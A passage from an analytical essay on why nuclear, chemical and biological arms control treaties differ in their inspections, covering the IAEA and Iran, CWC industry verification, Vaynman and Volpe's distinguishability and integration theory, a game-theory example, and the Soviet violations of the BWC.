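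The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which it adopted as a model in 1997. Countries that accept it give the agency more information, including about uranium mines and companies that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can go to more places at short notice and take swabs that may reveal tiny traces of nuclear material. The IAEA describes the aim as checking that a country's declaration is complete as well as correct. About 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but the NPT does not require it.

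Inspectors raised the alarm about North Korea more than a decade before it tested a bomb, but other governments failed to agree on a response that worked. The country had declared only a small amount of separated plutonium, but samples that the IAEA analysed in 1992 pointed to more reprocessing than it had admitted. When the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and threatened to leave the NPT. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production from 1994, but collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

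### Iran since June 2025

The IAEA's board of governors found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. The same day, Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

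The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but left it unclear what had happened to the uranium. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) puts Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60% at 440 kg in June 2025, and says there is no credible civilian reason for so much. At 60% enrichment, that stock would contain about 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors have not been able to check the stock since.

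Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in late June 2025. A new war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear sites were attacked again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) describes this as the first such report in 20 years and attributes it to Iran's failure to cooperate in an investigation of uranium traces at undeclared sites.

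The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's foreign ministry denied any non-compliance and blamed the loss of access on the American and Israeli attacks. The attacks help explain why Iran stopped cooperating in June 2025, but the board's earlier finding came before them.

*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that by November the only recent inspections had been at Iran's undamaged Bushehr power station. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Some Iranian politicians want to go further, and *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (Euronews, 2026) reports that members of parliament were discussing leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

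West Germany had hoped that inspection would make an attack less likely. Israel attacked Iran while inspectors were still working there, though the inspectors had been reporting serious problems. Other governments may now doubt that admitting inspectors will protect them. Still, the inspections before the war produced a fairly precise figure for the missing uranium, so any future inspectors will know how much they have to find.

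### What the CWC asks of chemical companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans chemical weapons completely and requires its members to destroy any they have. It came into force in April 1997, and every country except Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan has joined. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does the inspections. By July 2023, its inspectors had confirmed that members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared.

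Checking that nobody makes new weapons is harder because the chemical industry is enormous. Vaynman and Volpe put its output at $3–4 trillion a year, from thousands of plants. Many of those plants can switch between products, and nobody can tell a nerve agent from an ordinary industrial liquid by sight. The CWC makes the task manageable by sorting chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to their danger and commercial use. Larger plants that make unlisted organic chemicals must also report.

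| Category | What it covers | Who must declare |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Chemical weapons such as sarin, and their closest ingredients, with few peaceful uses | Almost all producers. A country may hold no more than 1 tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection |
| Schedule 2 | Ingredients with limited commercial uses, for example in inks and flame retardants | Plants handling more than 1 tonne a year, with lower limits for the most dangerous |
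| Schedule 3 | Dangerous chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene in plastics | Plants making more than 30 tonnes a year |
| Other organic chemicals | Unlisted products from plants that might be able to make listed ones | In most cases, plants making more than 200 tonnes a year |

The schedules determine which plants must report, but the ban also covers chemicals that aren't on them. Under the general purpose criterion, the convention bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose and quantity. Chlorine, for example, is on none of the schedules because industry uses so much of it, but using it as a weapon is still a violation.

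In 2019, the last year before the pandemic disrupted travel, the OPCW carried out 241 industrial inspections. Roughly 5,000 sites were open to inspection, so at that rate the average site would get a visit about once every 20 years. Inspectors visit sites with more dangerous chemicals much more often. A plant usually gets two to five days' notice, and the most common type of inspection lasts no more than a day. Inspectors tour the plant, compare its records with its declaration and sometimes take samples.

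Companies can protect their secrets through "managed access", which lets inspectors into the site but allows the hosts to cover sensitive equipment and lock away documents unrelated to chemical weapons. The OPCW can also set its instruments to compare a sample only with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty. Inspectors then learn whether any of those chemicals is present without learning the product's recipe.

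### Why American chemical companies supported the treaty

Western governments had insisted on compulsory inspections since the early 1980s, and the Soviet Union accepted them in 1987. Negotiators then had to work out how to inspect private companies. Vaynman and Volpe write that the chemical industry was initially wary, but governments persuaded it to accept inspections. Chemical plants already had to report to safety and environmental regulators and let them enter, so foreign inspectors were a smaller change than they would have been for a less regulated industry. Industry representatives also helped write the rules that protected their secrets.

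Trade secrets mattered less in the chemical industry than in some others. According to Tucker, in *Verification Provisions of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, most chemical products were not highly proprietary, and companies worried mainly about manufacturing methods that they had not patented or could not patent. Drug and biotechnology companies, which had more to lose, later opposed similar inspections for biological weapons.

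American exporters would also have lost business if the United States had stayed out of the convention, which restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that have not joined. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main lobby group, estimated that about $600 million a year in sales was at risk and campaigned for the treaty. It also wanted to distance ordinary chemical manufacturing from poison gas. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, five days before it came into force.

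Congress still limited what inspectors could do. American law allows the president to refuse a short-notice inspection on national security grounds and prohibits sending samples from American sites to laboratories abroad. These exceptions weakened the regime because other countries could cite them to justify their own restrictions. The exceptions came more from the military and politicians than from the chemical companies.

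### Syria, Russia and the inspection nobody has requested

Routine inspections cover only declared sites. Under the CWC, any member that suspects a violation elsewhere can request a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory. The other country has no right to refuse, though it can use managed access to limit what inspectors see. Three quarters of the OPCW's executive council can block a request that they consider abusive.

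No member has ever used this right to request an inspection. A government that did so might have to reveal its intelligence sources, and would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing. The accused country might also retaliate with its own request. A first request would also seem more dramatic the longer the right goes unused.

Syria joined the CWC in 2013, under threat of American military action after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy. But its declaration was incomplete, and OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out attacks with sarin and chlorine in 2017 and 2018. In 2021 the treaty's members suspended Syria's voting rights. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors return. The OPCW then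 estimated that the old programme might have involved more than 100 sites, many more than Assad had declared.

Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes in September 2017. Six months later, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury with a nerve agent from the Novichok group, which Soviet scientists had developed. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied involvement. The United States has also accused Russia of using a choking agent in Ukraine. Separately, the OPCW has found riot-control gas in samples from the front line there. The CWC allows police to use such gas but bans it as a method of warfare.

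Neither government seems to have relied on chemicals diverted from a commercial plant under routine inspection. State agencies ran the programmes and kept parts of them secret. Industry inspections may have closed one easy route to a weapon, but they could not force a government to declare its hidden laboratories.

### What the inspectors could list and count

Inspectors have worked inside both the nuclear and chemical industries, even though both were commercial. The market even gave inspectors some leverage, because countries wanted reactors and fuel, and chemical exporters wanted to keep their customers.

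Inspectors could also focus on a limited set of sites. The IAEA could concentrate on the few plants able to make bomb material. The OPCW can list the most dangerous chemicals and the larger plants that might make them, though it cannot track every chemical. Tucker points out that the volume of ingredients rises in proportion to the volume of chemical agent, and that an arsenal would require many tonnes and a fairly large industrial site. It is therefore reasonable to require declarations only from plants above a minimum size. A plant below the limit could still break the rules, but it would have trouble making enough agent to supply an army.

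## Was it the absence of a market that made nuclear limits possible?

Government laboratories developed the main weapons of mass destruction of the twentieth century, whereas companies now develop genetics, nanotechnology and robotics for sale. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, drew this contrast in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Wired, 2000). He thought that some of the new technologies were too dangerous to pursue. He called the older technologies "largely military" and wrote that the new ones were "being developed almost exclusively by corporate enterprises".

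Joy thought commerce would make limits harder to check. He wrote that nuclear technology in 1945 was "reasonably separable into commercial and military uses", and that nuclear tests and radioactivity were fairly easy to detect. Inspectors of a commercial technology would have far more places to visit, and companies would want to protect their secrets. But he did not argue that the lack of a market produced the nuclear treaties. In his contrast between government and commercial technologies, he put biological weapons on the government side with nuclear and chemical ones. His best example of restraint was America's decision to give up biological weapons, and he thought governments had handled nuclear weapons badly.

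Chyba and Greninger come closer to the full claim. They write that biotechnology is driven more by open research at companies and universities than by military programmes, and that neither Cold War arms control nor non-proliferation is a good model for it. Part of their reason is that advances in biology give small groups destructive power, which would be a problem even without a market. Harris lists only energy and research as civilian uses of nuclear technology, but gives a long list for biology.

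The absence of a market was clearly not enough by itself. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven, according to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026). There was no industry to protect, but seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and inspections could be used for spying. The two governments disagreed on other points too, and settled for a partial ban that year.

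### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe offer a more precise account. They examine 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves since the industrial revolution, from machine guns to cyber weapons. Some changed so much that they count more than once, making 29 cases in all. For each case, they ask whether the technology itself made it harder to agree on limits.

Their first variable is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. They consider what the technology looks like, how people develop and produce it, where and how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version into a weapon. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but many military drones look the same as commercial ones.

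The second variable, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Vaynman and Volpe score military and civilian integration separately, and a technology scores high if it has many uses and is cheap enough to spread. Integration matters because an inspector may learn about more than the weapon in question. An inspector looking for armed drones at a commercial drone factory could also learn about new batteries, or how many military drones of other kinds the factory could build in wartime. Vaynman and Volpe assume that governments care most about military secrets, with commercial secrets close behind.

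Low distinguishability means that governments need more inspection, and high integration makes inspection more costly to accept. Together, the two variables give four predictions.

| Distinguishability | Integration | Prediction | Episodes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The technology creates few obstacles to limits | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970, satellites before 1970 |
| High | High | Limits are possible if governments avoid or restrict inspections | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery |
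| Low | Low | Limits are possible on a narrow set of activities, usually with intrusive inspections | 6 | Nuclear technology, biotechnology before 1953 |
| Low | High | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology since 1953 |

A large civilian market does not rule out limits in this scheme. Merchant shipping was a worldwide industry in 1922, when the main naval powers agreed to limit their battleships and aircraft carriers. The treaty had no inspections. Warships had heavy armour and large guns, and shipyards built them differently from merchant ships, so each government could rely on its own intelligence services to spot violations and had no need to restrict or inspect the merchant fleet.

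### Rockets before and after the silo

When the United States proposed its missile freeze in 1964, both sides were still using converted missiles to reach space. A modified R-7 missile had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, and modified Atlas missiles carried early American space capsules. According to a 1962 American intelligence estimate, the Soviet space and missile programmes "used the same boosters and launching facilities".

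If a freeze had covered only missiles, either country could have stockpiled space rockets and converted them later. The Americans therefore wanted both sides to declare the factories that made either kind of rocket, announce every launch and let foreign observers see the rocket beforehand. The Soviet Union refused inspections, and the talks failed.

Over the next few years, long-range missiles and space rockets became less alike. Both countries put their missiles in underground silos to protect them from attack. Space rockets became larger and continued to use liquid fuel, and crews spent days preparing them on well-known launch pads. By 1971 American analysts could easily tell Soviet missiles from space rockets. In the SALT talks, the United States stopped asking for inspections, which removed one of the main obstacles of 1964.

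Better satellites also helped, but Vaynman and Volpe argue that the change in the rockets had its own effect. American satellites had found the main Soviet space facilities by 1962, but analysts still could not tell the two programmes apart. The 1971 estimate attributed the improvement to physical differences between the two programmes' rockets and launch sites.

However, the freeze might have failed anyway, for two reasons unrelated to space rockets. In their appendix, Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that the Soviet Union also had reason to refuse because it was still behind in missiles. American officials privately doubted their own proposal because they worried that inspections to check a ban on new reentry vehicles could reveal sensitive details of American warheads. They decided that such inspections were not in the country's interest.

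Later events are also hard to explain by the absence of a market alone. Companies began selling satellite launches, and some former Russian missile silos became civilian launch sites. The United States and Russia still agreed on New START in 2010, without any inspections of civilian rocket factories. The commercial rocket industry did not prevent limits on missiles, because the missiles were still recognisable and the rockets had few uses.

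That could change. Vaynman and Volpe note that China's space and missile programmes are more closely connected than the American and Soviet ones were. In 2020 Iran launched a satellite from a mobile launcher, which had previously been a clear sign of a missile.

### A spacecraft that could repair or destroy

The United States and the Soviet Union never managed to ban anti-satellite weapons, though they tried three times between 1978 and 1989. They signed SALT II and the INF Treaty in the same period. The anti-satellite talks are a useful comparison because they involved the same countries, and relations between them were at least similar.

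Space had once been an easy subject for arms control. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union joined a treaty that banned nuclear weapons in orbit and had no provisions for checking compliance. Satellites then had only a few uses, and American intelligence analysts were confident they could recognise a Soviet bomb in space.

By the late 1970s spacecraft could approach and dock with each other. A spacecraft that can reach a satellite to repair it can also disable it. Soviet negotiators often asked that a ban cover the Space Shuttle, which the United States was about to introduce. The Americans replied that they would never use the shuttle as a weapon, but struggled to find a way for the Soviet Union to check this.

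Inspections could have helped, but by then they would have revealed much more, because American forces used satellites for surveillance and to direct precise attacks, and companies used them for shipping and surveying. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that some spacecraft built for other purposes would inevitably be able to attack satellites, so nobody could verify a complete ban. It added that disclosing information through inspections could "create an unacceptable risk".

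The dispute over the shuttle arose because a peaceful vehicle could also serve as a weapon. It did not depend on a commercial space industry, since the shuttle belonged to NASA, a government agency. Vaynman and Volpe mention that other scholars blame the failure on worsening relations after 1979 and new fears about the nuclear balance. They reply that the first talks had stalled well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. This is a fair answer for the 1978–79 talks but a weaker one for those of 1981–82, when relations were very poor.

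### An industry with few uses

Joy's description of nuclear technology as "reasonably separable" fits missiles and warheads better than it fits nuclear fuel. Vaynman and Volpe score nuclear technology low on distinguishability, because the same enrichment plant can serve civilian or military purposes. They differ partly because Joy was describing 1945, before there were any nuclear power stations, while Vaynman and Volpe cover the following 75 years. In 1968 the US State Department concluded that the countries with the most advanced peaceful programmes would also be closest to a bomb.

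A State Department official said in 1967 that the United States could often find another country's nuclear plants by its own means, but usually needed inspectors to learn what was going on inside. Governments accepted those inspectors under the NPT, even though electricity companies owned many of the plants. Since nuclear power had a market, the absence of one cannot explain why governments accepted inspection.

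Vaynman and Volpe attribute nuclear limits to the technology's narrow range of uses. Nuclear technology produces electricity, explosives and radioactive isotopes, and the list has hardly grown in seventy years. It is also expensive, and governments usually keep it separate from other military and industrial sites. West German objections to the NPT fit this explanation, because they concerned only nuclear trade secrets.

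The US–Soviet treaties and the NPT therefore succeeded for somewhat different reasons. The missile treaties limited equipment that was easy to recognise and that only governments wanted. The NPT dealt with a real industry, but one with few plants and few connections to the rest of the economy.

### The same scores for chemicals and biology

Chemicals are a harder test of the theory. Their military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, but their integration is mixed. Armies kept chemical weapons in specialist units with a narrow range of tasks, whereas almost every civilian industry uses chemicals. The theory predicts a treaty with inspections if military secrets matter most, but it predicts arms control to fail if commercial secrets matter most.

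Vaynman and Volpe decided how to classify chemicals by looking at the negotiations over the chemical weapons treaty. The armed forces saw benefits in inspections and few risks, and the chemical companies had few valuable secrets left to protect. Vaynman and Volpe therefore put chemicals in the same category as nuclear technology, and they count the treaty as strong support for their theory.

Biotechnology since 1953 has the same scores as chemicals, including low military integration and high civilian integration. Yet Vaynman and Volpe put it in the dead zone. They argue that biotechnology companies were still making important discoveries, guarded them closely and actively opposed inspections.

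This is a reasonable account of how the two industries differed, but it means the scores alone cannot explain why only one of them has international inspectors. The explanation also depends on how valuable the companies' secrets were and how strongly the companies resisted, and Vaynman and Volpe judged this when they already knew how the negotiations had ended. If they had put chemicals in the dead zone, the CWC would have been a serious counterexample to the theory.

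### Did the market come before the BWC?

The timing of the BWC is another difficulty. Vaynman and Volpe begin their second period for biotechnology in 1953, when scientists discovered the structure of DNA. But they say commercial interest took off only in 1973, when a new technique allowed scientists to combine DNA from different organisms. American regulators approved the first genetically engineered drug, a diabetes treatment, in 1982. By 2000 there were more than 125 such drugs.

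The BWC opened for signature in 1972 without provisions for inspections, before there was a genetic engineering industry that could have blocked them. But other civilian uses of biology were already common, since drug companies had been mass-producing medicines such as penicillin since the 1940s. Vaynman and Volpe also cite research suggesting that the negotiators could see biology spreading through science and industry and expected that effective inspections would have to be extremely intrusive.

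If the second period began in 1973 instead, the BWC would fall in the first period, for which Vaynman and Volpe score biotechnology low on both kinds of integration. The theory would then better explain why a treaty was possible, but it would be worse at explaining why the treaty had no inspectors.

If the dates are left as they are, the BWC is a problem for the theory, which predicts almost no agreements in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe rate the case as only "moderate" support. They point out that the treaty had no means of verification and that the Soviet Union violated it in ways that were hard to detect. They suggest that no treaty might have been better than this one.

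Vaynman and Volpe give a political explanation for why governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States had already decided to end its own programme because it saw little military value in biological weapons, and it assumed, wrongly, that the Soviet Union would have little reason to cheat. The technology's wide use did not stop governments from banning a weapon that at least one of them no longer wanted, but it did make the ban difficult to check.

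Daley reaches a similar judgement about the later attempts to add inspections. He thinks they failed partly because of the nature of biotechnology and partly because governments argued about commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls. In his view, the technology made those political disputes harder to settle.

### How strong is the evidence?

Only five of the 29 episodes are in the dead zone, and one of them adds little evidence. Vaynman and Volpe count ordinary motor vehicles, such as the pickup trucks that many armed groups fit with guns, as strong support because no treaty limits them. But they describe no attempt to negotiate such a treaty, and governments may have seen no point in one.

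Vaynman and Volpe are careful about this problem elsewhere. They left out semiconductors, electricity and railways, all of which would have scored low on distinguishability and high on integration. No treaty limits the military use of these technologies, so including them would have made the theory look more successful. They excluded them partly because governments had little to gain from limits, a reason that also seems to apply to pickup trucks.

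The scores also depend on the judgement of Vaynman and Volpe, who designed the variables, scored the technologies and decided how well each outcome matched the prediction. They published their scoring rules and case studies, so others can challenge particular decisions. But they scored each variable only as high or low, a scale so crude that it puts nuclear technology in the same category as the firearms of 1520 to 1840.

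Whether governments reach an agreement also depends on other things, including the balance of power, domestic politics and trust. Vaynman and Volpe accept this and claim only that technology makes some agreements harder when everything else is equal. It seldom is in real negotiations, although the contrast between missiles and anti-satellite weapons comes fairly close. That contrast is probably their best evidence, and it favours distinguishability over the absence of a market as an explanation for nuclear limits.

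### A worked example

Vaynman and Volpe focus mainly on what governments can find out about each other. A market also changes what a government gains by cheating. The example below uses invented numbers to show how the two effects combine.

In a simple model, two countries repeatedly choose whether to develop a technology with a military use. If neither develops it, each gets a payoff of 3 per round. If both develop it, each gets 1. If only one develops it, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each country does better by developing the technology whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

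Repetition makes restraint possible, because each country can threaten to race for good if it catches the other cheating. A cheat gains 4 − 3 = 1 at first, then loses 3 − 1 = 2 in every later round. Let w be the weight that a government puts on the next round compared with the present one. If w is 0.5, for example, a point in the next round is worth half a point now. The later losses add up to 2w/(1 − w), and restraint holds if they are at least as large as the gain of 1:

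w ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3

Suppose the technology also earns its developer b per round in the market, and the treaty bans it completely. A country that cheats gains 1 + b at first and loses only 2 − b per round in the later race, because both countries can then sell the technology. The minimum weight rises to (1 + b)/3. If b is 1, this is 2/3. If b is 2, a country gets 3 per round from racing, the same as from restraint, so it has nothing to lose by cheating and no incentive to keep to the treaty.

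Slow detection has a similar effect. If a country notices cheating only after three rounds, the cheater gets the higher payoff three times before the race begins. The minimum weight becomes the cube root of (1 + b)/3. For a delay of ten rounds, it is the tenth root of the same quantity.

| Market income from the technology | Minimum weight if cheating is noticed after 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds |
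|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| b = 1 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| b = 2 | Restraint fails | Restraint fails | Restraint fails |

Governments can avoid the market problem by banning only weapons and leaving civilian work free, as the BWC does. Both countries then earn b whether or not they cheat, so b no longer affects the decision and the top row applies. But cheating is harder to spot among legitimate laboratories, so detection is slower. With a delay of three rounds, the minimum weight is 0.69, slightly worse than the 0.67 for a complete ban with b = 1 and quick detection. Exempting civilian work is much more valuable when the market is larger. At b = 2, a complete ban fails, but a ban on weapons alone can still work.

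Inspectors could detect cheating sooner, but they could also expose secrets. Suppose that inspections lower each country's payoff by c per round while the treaty lasts, and reveal cheating after one round. The minimum weight is then 1/(3 − c). If c is 1, the minimum is 0.5, lower than the 0.69 required without inspectors. If c is 2, restraint under inspection has a payoff of only 1, no more than an arms race, and the treaty fails. Vaynman and Volpe describe this problem for technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish.

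A market can also make restraint easier if other countries can exclude a violator from it. Suppose again that the treaty bans only weapons and that b is 1, but a country caught cheating loses its market income. It then loses 3 instead of 2 in each later round. If detection takes one round, the minimum weight falls from 1/3 to 1/4. The CWC restricts trade with non-members, which puts the same kind of pressure on countries to join.

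The example is much simpler than real arms control. It has only two countries, while biotechnology involves many. It also treats market income as if governments received it directly, when most of it goes to companies, which have a reason to lobby against limits.

Missile silos belong near the top left of the table, because the missiles in them had no commercial market and satellites could spot new silos during construction. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) also belongs in the top row, because it doesn't restrict civilian biology. But it belongs much further to the right, because a government could violate it for years without being detected.

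## Why does the ban on biological weapons have no inspectors?

The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) throughout its membership, from 1975 until it broke up in 1991. Other governments suspected this for much of that time but had no right to send anyone to check. The BWC has no inspectors, and no agency like the IAEA or the OPCW to employ them. Tuzmukhamedov points out in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...* that the whole treaty is barely half as long as the single article of the Chemical Weapons Convention that sets up the OPCW.

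Governments twice decided against inspectors. In 1971 the negotiators left them out, and even Britain, which had proposed the treaty, thought verification was impossible. In 2001 the United States rejected a detailed plan to add them.

### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

The United States had run a biological weapons programme since the Second World War. On 25 November 1969 Richard Nixon announced that it would end the programme, whatever other countries did. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which Henry Kissinger signed the same day, confined American work to defensive research and required the Pentagon to recommend what to do with existing stocks. In February 1970 Nixon extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that some living things produce.

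Under the same memorandum, the United States kept its chemical weapons, to deter other countries from using theirs and to retaliate if they did. Officials saw less reason to keep biological weapons, which were hard to include in battle plans because they act slowly and their effects depend on the weather. American nuclear weapons also already gave other countries a strong reason not to attack. According to the speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said privately that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep an offensive option, but Defense Secretary Melvin Laird supported giving it up.

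Another reason was the fear that poorer countries would copy the superpowers. In October 1969 an official at Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office (1969) wrote to Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who campaigned against biological weapons. The official could not imagine the United States and the Soviet Union using these weapons on each other, since they had more effective ways to destroy themselves. The official worried instead that if the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded, countries without nuclear weapons would turn to biological ones as a cheap substitute. Those countries would not sign a ban unless the superpowers did too.

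This motive makes it harder to take the official view of the weapons at face value. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* argues that secret American field trials had already shown that biological weapons could kill on a massive scale. On this account, Nixon renounced them partly to mislead other countries into thinking they were not worth having. But even deadly weapons can add very little to an arsenal of more than 25,000 nuclear warheads. The article also mentions the Vietnam War, during which the United States faced heavy criticism for spraying herbicides. Renouncing germ weapons was a way to improve the country's reputation without giving up much military power.

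### What happened to Britain's draft

The draft treaty that Britain proposed in the summer of 1969 contained no inspectorate, only a procedure for investigating complaints. According to the Foreign Office letter, officials did not think proper verification was possible, and preferred an unverified ban to none. They thought it was impossible to check that nobody anywhere was doing anything illegal, but much easier to investigate a charge about particular people at a particular place. Fred Mulley, the minister responsible for disarmament, made the same argument in Parliament. When an MP asked whether investigators could act before anyone had complained, Mulley found it "extremely difficult to see" how they could, according to Hansard (1969).

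Under the British draft, a charge that a country was making biological weapons would go to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member could veto an investigation. The Foreign Office admitted that such an investigation might achieve little, because a guilty government could destroy the evidence before investigators arrived. A charge that a country had used the weapons would go to the UN secretary-general, whose investigation nobody could veto. Officials had more hope for investigations of use, since the pattern of an outbreak might show fairly conclusively whether it was natural.

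The Soviet Union at first objected to a separate treaty on biological weapons and wanted to ban chemical weapons at the same time. In March 1971 it changed its position and, with its allies, submitted the *Draft Convention Submitted to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament* (Office of the Historian, 1971), from which the final treaty developed. Joseph Godber, a British minister, told Parliament that November that the treaty differed from Britain's version mainly in dropping an express ban on use and the secretary-general's role (Hansard, 1971). He called the result "the best available compromise" and warned that reopening it could put the whole treaty at risk.

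The negotiators therefore removed a way to investigate attacks, but it would not have uncovered a secret factory in peacetime. In the SALT talks, satellites could take the place of the inspectors Moscow refused to admit, but nothing in a biological weapons programme was as easy to recognise as a missile silo.

On 5 August 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Biological Weapons Convention. The UN General Assembly approved the text by 110 votes to none in December, and the convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972, six weeks before Nixon and Brezhnev signed SALT I.

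### What the convention bans, and where a member can complain

Article I forbids members ever to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins unless "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" justify the type and quantity. This is a general purpose criterion, like the one in the CWC. Article I also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes. Article II requires members to destroy banned items or convert them to peaceful use.

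A vaccine company can legally keep the bacteria that cause anthrax because it needs them for its work. A government that grew the same bacteria to fill bombs would break the treaty, even if its laboratory looked identical. Because the rule depends on purpose, it covers even organisms that nobody could create in 1972, but it gives an inspector little to measure. The Biological Weapons Convention has no equivalent of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules of chemicals and thresholds in tonnes.

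Defensive work also makes the ban hard to verify. The treaty allows work for "protective" purposes and does not mention research among the banned activities. Nixon's memorandum had already reserved the right to study offensive aspects of biological agents where defence planning required it. Two governments can do the same experiment, one to design a vaccine and the other to design a weapon, and an outsider might need to read their plans to know which is which.

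Members that suspect a violation can ask for consultations under Article V. If those fail, Article VI lets them complain to the Security Council, which can order an investigation. The United States, Britain and Russia, which look after the treaty, can each veto an investigation, as can France and China. According to Wikipedia's *Biological Weapons Convention*, only Russia has ever used Article VI. It did so in 2022, over what the article calls a debunked conspiracy theory about weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for the investigation.

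### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme just after signing the ban. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for developing drugs and vaccines. Biopreparat made some medicines, but much of its work was for the military. Soviet leaders reportedly assumed that the Americans had only pretended to close their own programme.

Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, gave the best-known estimates of the programme's size. He said that Biopreparat had more than 30,000 staff and that the whole programme, including the armed forces and other ministries, had about 60,000. Outsiders have never been able to audit these numbers, but even with half as many people it would have been by far the largest biological weapons programme in history.

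The outside world got its first strong clue that the Soviet Union was breaking the ban in April 1979, when an accident at a military plant in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) released anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States asked for an explanation in 1980, but it had no way to get investigators into the city, and a complaint to the Security Council would have met a Soviet veto.

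Meselson, who at first found the meat story plausible, led a team to the city in 1992 and 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers interviewed families and read the names on gravestones. They mapped where victims had been in the days before they fell ill. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military plant, and animals had died in villages farther along the same line. Contaminated meat was unlikely to have produced that pattern. This was the kind of inquiry the Foreign Office had had in mind in 1969, but it began thirteen years after the outbreak.

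### The defectors and the visits

Western governments learned what Biopreparat was from people who had worked there. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a programme much larger than British and American intelligence had suspected. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed much of the account.

Margaret Thatcher and George H. W. Bush raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, which avoided a public quarrel while they were negotiating over Germany and nuclear weapons. In January 1991, American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts said the work was defensive, but the visitors came away convinced that it was not. They knew from Pasechnik which buildings to ask about.

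Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet programme had existed, and ordered an end to it that April. He had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, and acknowledged that the military had caused it. In September the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to let each other's experts visit non-military biological sites and, later, military ones.

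The visits to civilian sites took place in 1993 and 1994. Because the arrangement was reciprocal, Russian experts also visited Western facilities, including plants of the private American drug company Pfizer, even though the deal was meant to investigate a Soviet government programme. The three governments then failed to agree on rules for military sites, and the process gradually ended in the mid-1990s. The American and British teams never got into the Russian military laboratories at the centre of the old programme.

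The Soviet case supports both sides of the argument over inspection. Inspectors on a routine visit, without a defector's help, might well have believed the cover story about vaccines. However, many of Biopreparat's sites were known institutes with civilian names, which a treaty could have required the Soviet Union to declare. Regular visits would have forced managers to keep the story convincing to foreign specialists.

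### Iraq

Iraq signed the BWC in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, when the Security Council demanded it after the Gulf War. The Council also sent a special commission, UNSCOM, with powers that no government would accept voluntarily. Its inspectors could go anywhere, interview staff and demand documents, and economic sanctions would continue until Iraq satisfied the inspectors.

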